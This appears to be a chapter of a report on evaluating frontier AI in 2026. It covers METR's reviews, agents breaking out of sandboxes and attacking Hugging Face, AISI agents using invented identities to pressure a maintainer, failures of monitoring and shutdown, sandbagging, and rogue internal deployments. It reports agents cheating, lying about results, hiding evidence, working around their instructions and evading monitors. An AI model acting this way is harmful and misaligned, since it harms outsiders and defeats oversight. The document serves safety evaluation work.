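METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had cheated in METR's tests, OpenAI had told METR about other incidents inside the company, and the model had often misbehaved quite openly. METR argued that if OpenAI could detect and report these problems, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking or pretending to be aligned during training.

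The argument depends on how OpenAI found the problems. METR pointed to extensive monitoring of the model's use inside the company, OpenAI's willingness to share incidents, and the fact that it had refrained from training against the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals bad intentions, the model may learn to stop revealing them without giving them up.

Catching clumsy cheating, however, is limited evidence that one could catch careful cheating. Evaluators see only the misbehaviour that someone detected, and the undetected cases may be of a different kind. Some of the incidents at OpenAI were also not entirely innocent or clumsy, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's argument is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was good than that Sol had no hidden aims.

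If open misbehaviour is partly reassuring, its disappearance in later models is not necessarily good news, as METR acknowledged. A model that stops cheating in tests may have become more honest, or better at recognising tests or avoiding detection.

Claude Fable 5.2 may already present this problem. On a benchmark still in development, peralice found that it cheated in about 10% of runs, and hardly at all in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. A closer reading cast doubt on the initial impression that Fable 5.2 was more honest. Some runs that had seemed to be false alarms contained lies, in which the model misreported numbers from its own code. It also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 avoided recognisable traps but otherwise lied and exploited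 weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5.

To distinguish honesty from concealment, an evaluator could check whether misbehaviour has fallen as much in real use as in tests, and whether the model's internal activity has changed along with its behaviour. The evaluator would also need to know whether the developer had used reports from its monitors to train the model, since that could teach the model to avoid the monitors. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

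## Keeping the agent contained while it is tested

To draw out a model's full ability, evaluators take steps such as removing its refusals and switching off the filters that block hacking requests. These steps also make the model more dangerous to test. The usual protection is a sandbox, a set of simulated computers that should keep the agent's actions away from real systems. If the agent gets out, or if the evaluator has given it internet access, it can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

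Containment mattered little in 2023, when agents could complete only the easiest of ARC Evals' replication tasks. By the summer of 2026, METR had collected 44 cases in which agents from the main AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI and AISI have each published a detailed account of an incident that began as a routine hacking test.

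### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Some of the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

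| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Late in the month, an OpenAI team notices this and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes its hacking tests. |
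| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. |
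| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also downloaded four private collections of its code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters, which the attacking agents lacked, blocked the work. It had to switch to a model it could run itself.

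OpenAI acknowledged that earlier signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Some of its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand its significance. The monitoring systems also failed to warn the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board. The combination seems less rare than OpenAI suggests, because evaluators often give persistent models hard tasks and large budgets, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting into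 systems they were not supposed to use.

OpenAI also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

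Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back, but most carried on. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it, whereas OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hiding the answers better would therefore probably not have prevented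 the attack.

These findings have limits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and could redact the report, though the investigators said that every important redaction was marked. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data.

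### AISI's runs on the open internet

In August AISI disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, which AISI had run with seven models to compare two of its simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, which was then common practice. The agents had not escaped from the sandbox.

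In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

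AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public admission, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. It wrote that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

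Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 in 35 for Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that this agent had left online.

The cause is not entirely clear either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means, which may have pushed the agent towards other methods. In others, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering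 (manipulating people to get into a system). Evaluators cannot assume that the next model will treat the same actions as off limits.

### Real behaviour in an unusual setting

Both incidents show what agents did when nobody had prompted them to attack outsiders. In one respect, this makes them more informative than a staged test of propensity, where a model may behave differently because it thinks nothing is at stake. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack explicitly noted that they had permission to attack only their assigned target. AISI's case is less clear, because AISI could not tell when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

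Neither incident shows how a released model behaves with its safeguards on. OpenAI never released the research model, and Sol and Mythos 5 were running without their hacking filters. OpenAI later found that the instructions and scaffold from its products could reduce a model's tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. Even a reduction that large would not necessarily rule out the attack, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and a single agent started the main message board.

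The incidents are more directly relevant to internal deployment. OpenAI says models in its research often run without the safeguards it applies to products, so similar conditions can arise inside a developer even when no one is running a hacking test. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Realism against containment

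AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Without it, an agent may fail because it lacks a program that any criminal could get in minutes, and the evaluator will underestimate the danger. Success against realistic targets is also better evidence of what the agent could do to a real company. But making a test more like a real attack increases the damage a misdirected agent can do.

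Cutting off the internet can make a task impossible, and impossible tasks encourage agents to break containment. In May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. Its sandbox blocked the internet, so the agent tried to break through an internal service to reach them. Evaluators should therefore check that each task can be solved inside the sandbox. Deliberately impossible tasks are useful for catching cheating, but they probably need the strictest containment.

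Evaluators also have to check that a test meant to be offline has no internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing after someone accidentally gave them internet access.

As a compromise between an open internet connection and none, an evaluator can supply the necessary tools in advance, allow only approved sites, or provide a stored copy of the web. The best option depends on the claim being tested. An agent needs no outside connection to show that it can exploit a flaw in a program, but evaluators can only simulate the strangers and police a rogue agent would have to deal with.

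Clear instructions are easy to write and may help, but they do not contain an agent. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it used. Wijk and colleagues studied the instructions and reported that the wording clearly limited agents to one intended flaw in the target. The agents discussed this rule at length and then put enormous effort into getting around it.

### Watching a run and stopping it

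AISI now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, checks that tasks are solvable, and live monitoring that can block an action. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and plans to have METR review the incident.

OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August. It began adding several independent barriers around its test systems, so that no single flaw would let an agent out. It also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and told staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI said its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

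A month later, on 20 September, these defences failed. An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. An evaluator therefore needs to test the shutdown as well as the monitoring, preferably on a harmless run.

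OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that proved false, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further test attacks to look for others. Under the plan OpenAI had published in August, high-risk work may not reach the live internet, directly or through other systems. The company was also developing tools that use its own models to regularly test whether such restrictions hold.

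Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect stronger controls alone to prevent similar incidents. The fact that a sandbox held last year's model is weak evidence that it will hold the next one, particularly when the test is meant to measure how much better the new model is at breaking into things. Evaluators have to choose the containment before they know how capable the model is, so they should plan for one considerably more capable than they expect.

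## Judging risk from the evidence

After running the tests and checking the results for cheating, an evaluator still has to judge how dangerous the model is. A success is stronger evidence than a failure. Breaking into a test network once, without cheating, proves that the model can break into that network. But a model that fails ten times may still have the ability, because it may have run out of tokens, misread the instructions or held back. Failures therefore only make the ability less likely, and how much less depends on how often the test would detect the ability in a model that had it.

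### How much a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. The figures in this example are hypothetical. For a model that passes a test without raising an alarm, the rule is:

P(D | clean) = P(D) × (1 − s) / [P(D) × (1 − s) + (1 − P(D)) × (1 − f)]

- P(D) is the prior, the probability before the test that the model has the dangerous ability. Here it is 10%.
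- s is the detection rate, the chance that the test catches the ability in a model that has it. Here it is 80%.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags a model that lacks the ability. Here it is 5%.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models like this one have the dangerous ability. The test detects it in 80 of them and misses it in 20. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 models without it and clears the other 855. Of the 875 models the test clears, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.3%.

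If poor elicitation or sandbagging cuts the detection rate to 40%, the test misses 60 dangerous models instead of 20, and the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises to 60 in 915, or about 6.6%. The evaluator cannot tell from a clean result which detection rate applies.

The prior matters just as much, and it tends to rise with each generation of models.

| Probability before the test | After a clean result, 80% detection | After a clean result, 40% detection |
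|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 21% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% |

A second clean test would help if the two tests miss problems for unrelated reasons. Clean results from two independent tests, each with an 80% detection rate, would lower the 10% to about 0.5%. But a model that sandbags on one test will probably sandbag on the other, and in that case the second result adds almost nothing.

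The test flags 125 of the 1,000 models, and 80 of those are dangerous, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 64%. Most false alarms should come from causes such as cheating or leaked answers, which a reviewer can find by reading the runs. If the reviewer rules out nine in ten false alarms, the probability rises to about 95%. Reading the runs cannot similarly prove that a model that failed the tasks is unable to do them.

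Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what the ability could lead to. Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as an example threshold. To stay under it, the evaluator would have to believe that a model with the ability has less than about a 4.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, or less than 1.5% with the weaker test.

Real evaluators rarely publish numbers like these, partly because nobody knows the detection rate of most tests, but they do argue about detection rates. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low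 but not negligible". That verdict is reasonable when the prior is low, but the same doubt about detection could have changed the conclusion if the prior had been higher.

### GPT-5: a score and some assurances

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 still relied mainly on a test score. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* puts the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and lists three threat models: automated AI research, rogue replication and sabotage. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

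The score supports this because each threat seems to require an agent that can work reliably for far longer than two hours. The margin was also wide enough that a sizeable error would not have changed the conclusion. In January 2026 METR raised the estimate to about three and a half hours, which is still far shorter than a research project lasting weeks.

But GPT-5 could have scored low by deliberately underperforming. METR's main evidence against this came from the model's written reasoning. How far to trust that reasoning depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the model, which METR could not learn by running more tasks. OpenAI therefore filled gaps in the argument by giving METR assurances on points like this.

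Readers cannot see exactly what OpenAI promised. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published report left out after OpenAI's review, including further details and the specific wording of the "assurance checklist". He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

A company's assurance is evidence to the extent that the company would be unlikely to give it if it were false. A specific written answer about training is some evidence, because employees would know if it were false and might say so. A vague answer is much weaker evidence, because the company could give it honestly even if the problem existed. Readers who can't see the wording have to trust METR's judgment of whether the answer was specific or vague.

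METR used the assurances to supplement a measurement for GPT-5. It set its own measurement aside for GPT-5.6 Sol, so in effect it started from an estimate based on the long-term trend, and its tests did little to change that estimate.

### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

An evaluator can also judge the developer's argument instead of testing the model. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

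Many of the problems were with a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 METR experiment, described by its researcher Thomas Kwa, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved a lot since then and people have more practice using them, so people may now underestimate the benefit, but there is little reason to think self-reports have become precise. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, the median respondent put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

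METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. The second kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its case. The lack of reports is informative because three months of public use is a large and varied test, and full automation of a field would be hard to miss. It would be much less informative about a model that only Anthropic's staff were using.

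Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published an updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, alongside the original, but recommended reading the original because it covered the case as Anthropic first made it. This is good practice because readers cannot tell how good the developer's unaided judgement was if the evaluator's criticisms disappear from the record once the developer has fixed the text.

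That judgement matters because a developer with a weak argument for a true conclusion may not notice when the conclusion stops being true. METR recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, which would change before full automation arrived. Within a few months, METR was mainly trying to measure speed-up short of full automation, which Anthropic's argument had left out.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2: a few hard tasks and some questions

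In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

The second claim concerns how earlier models affected a company's work, so no test of Opus 5.5 could settle it, and an evaluator has to ask the company. Even for the first claim, METR used only five tasks. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests how well a model reasons about conceptual arguments that people have rated.

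Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research and "far from substituting" for its scientists and engineers. It also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These statements can both be true, but they leave very different impressions, and readers need the number to judge how close the company is to its threshold.

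METR based its favourable comparison of Claude Mythos 5.2 with Claude Fable 5.1 mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The speedrun is only one task, so it is a narrow basis for a claim about checkable work in general, but a strong performance on it is still evidence of ability.

METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. A few tasks provide much weaker support for this conclusion than for a claim about what the model can do. The conclusion rests largely on background knowledge, such as how far earlier models were from full automation and what failures Anthropic's researchers could see in the model's work. METR referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

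### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In that assessment, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic, rather than what one model could do. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

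The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out some of the most important uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

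Including models from all developers brings the figure down to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would exaggerate the later growth, making 1.9 too high. The choice of baseline could also inflate the figure. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores harder to interpret.

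Internal data helped with one of these problems. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Scores for newer, unreleased models stay on the steeper line, which makes that reading much less plausible. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could include models the company never released on the same timeline.

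The published figures alone do not establish that progress has doubled. METR also based its judgement on evidence that the public cannot see: internal measures of training, data on computing power and staffing, and Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can speed up because it has hired people or bought more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It described this as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

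The split matters for the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

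If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic would then be just short of the threshold if AI alone must produce the doubling, but would have reached it if the overall pace must double with AI as the main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already passed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

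The evidence is not precise enough to settle this disagreement. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so an evaluator can say at most that Anthropic may well have crossed the threshold. That is compatible with METR's view that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, because the threshold is an early warning. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers did describe "signs of life" there.

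### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

Figures for AI's effect on Anthropic range from about 1.4 to 12. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things.

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, all developers' models included (METR) | 1.4 times | Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate |
| AECI, main analysis (METR) | 1.9 times | The same |
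| Estimate for mid-2026 (Kwa) | About 2.5 times | Researchers' total output, counting only AI's help with code |
| Staff survey, March 2026 (Kwa) | 4 times | Median self-reported output |
| Code merged per contributor, second quarter of 2026 (Kwa) | 8 times | Lines of code per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Informal polls on Slack, October 2026 (Brinsa) | About 12 times | How much faster staff felt they did their own work |

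Kwa tried to extrapolate from the code to the research with a three-step calculation. The opinions are his own, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

1. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.
2. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and AI gives no help with anything else. A standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) then puts the increase in a researcher's total output at 8^0.5, or 2.83 times.
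3. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which a faster programmer does not create. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, overall progress speeds up by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times.

The second step depends little on how code and other work combine. Kwa also treated them as partial substitutes, so that researchers could do more of one and less of the other, or as complements, so that each was of little use without the other. The result stayed within 3% of 2.83 over a wide range of these assumptions. It is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 experiment, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output then increases by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08, which Greenblatt's formula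 converts into overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The true figure could be lower still, because researchers may be writing code that contributes little and that they wouldn't have written by hand. But AI surely also helps with some of the work that isn't coding, which would raise the estimate.

The conversion in the third step was in dispute. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that making researchers work around 40 times faster would far more than double progress. Greenblatt's formula puts progress at 7.6 times its previous speed in that case. The formula also implies that a true fourfold gain would already double progress, so either staff were overestimating their gains or Anthropic was closer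 to its threshold than it thought, and both seem likely.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the doubling to the speedup in researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally in finding better algorithms, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she estimates that the speedup needed today is around ten times, which she notes is close to the 12 in the polls.

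The match is less impressive than it sounds, because equally reasonable assumptions could have halved or doubled her estimate, and METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. But the reasoning explains how employees could feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast. An evaluator who took the employees' figure as a measure of progress would overstate the danger, and one who saw only a modest rise in benchmark scores might miss how much of the researchers' work AI was already doing.

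### What outsiders can check

The November assessment is much harder for outsiders to check than GPT-5's time horizon was. The redacted material includes even METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up.

In return, METR got information that a test score for one released model would almost entirely have missed. It saw the scores of models that no outsider had used and could rule out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration and found no obvious ones for the coming year.

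Readers therefore have to judge the evaluators as well as the evidence, and METR disclosed some of the information they need. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also listed reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate.

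Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. To Mowshowitz, this suggests that they had underrated evidence that was already public. Their low expectations also make the finding a little more credible, because people who expect a small effect are less likely to read a large one into ambiguous data.

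An evaluator could make this kind of judgement easier to check by recording numerical predictions before the results are known. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but did not publish them. METR could give a sealed copy of its own forecast to a third party and release it once the model is public. Outsiders still would not see the redacted evidence, but after a few such forecasts they would know how often METR had read such evidence correctly.

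## Why a passed evaluation does not make deployment safe

Releasing a model may still be dangerous even if an evaluator has tested it thoroughly and judged it correctly. The judgement covers one version of the model, with particular tools, in the situations the evaluator tried. The developer has probably already been using the model internally. After the release, users will give it new tools, run many copies together and put it in situations that nobody tested.

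### Use inside the company before release

METR argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* that testing before release is not enough to manage the risks. An agent working inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and a model could misbehave during training. A test timed to the public launch catches none of this. METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work.

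A month later, METR (2025) applied the same reasoning to its own tests of GPT-4.5. It thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but mainly because of what it knew about current models in general. It wrote that its tests could not rule out every large-scale risk, partly because they did not address internal deployment.

The Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, was METR's first attempt to assess that risk directly. It covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

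In assessing whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR found that they were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. But they were weak at strategic judgement and stealth, which would have made it hard to keep a rogue deployment hidden.

To assess agents' motives, METR put little weight on propensity tests or staged demonstrations. It relied more on incidents, which it collected from system cards, private reports by the companies and cases of agents cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and how much the agent did to avoid detection. Agents routinely overreached or deceived when given hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent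 took egregious action to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment in early 2026 was therefore probably a mundane one, such as getting more computing power to finish a task.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail against a determined opponent. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, whereas the models of the time had to write out any long chain of reasoning. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought those models would find it very hard to do the same. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had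 spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

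Both limits hold only if the company is already looking for the problem. In July, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until more than a week after it began. The incident shows how long agents can work together on something forbidden before the right people notice, although it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the runs itself.

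METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The report came out 64 days after the period it covers. At the growth rate METR had estimated in January, time horizons would have risen by about 40% in that time.

A developer can narrow this gap by testing a model before its staff start using it widely and by monitoring it afterwards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies whose AI agents do much of the research should still understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Detecting such misuse would also help against rogue deployments, because a rogue agent needs computing power to run.

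### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the model as it was when tested. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to complete. Better tools can have as large an effect with no change to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

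Some agents can also change their own set-up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to messages, files and other tools. These agents kept long-term memories and could rewrite their operating instructions. After a month of use, such an agent may be following instructions that no evaluator has read.

Cheaper computing also matters because it lets people try more often. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts, a criminal who can afford 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success. If the price of running the model falls by a factor of ten, the criminal can afford 500 attempts, and the chance rises above 99%. An evaluator who based the test budget on what an attacker could afford at the old price would have to revise it.

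Customers may also fine-tune the model. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect what customers do with it, but cannot inspect what someone who has stolen the weights does.

The remedy is to treat a result as valid only for a specified checkpoint, set of tools and computing budget, and to agree in advance which changes require a new test. Nobody can repeat a full assessment for every small update, but a developer could rerun a short set of tasks that were just too hard for the model last time, and call the evaluator back if the model starts to succeed.

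### Many agents working together

Evaluators mostly test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) investigated whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

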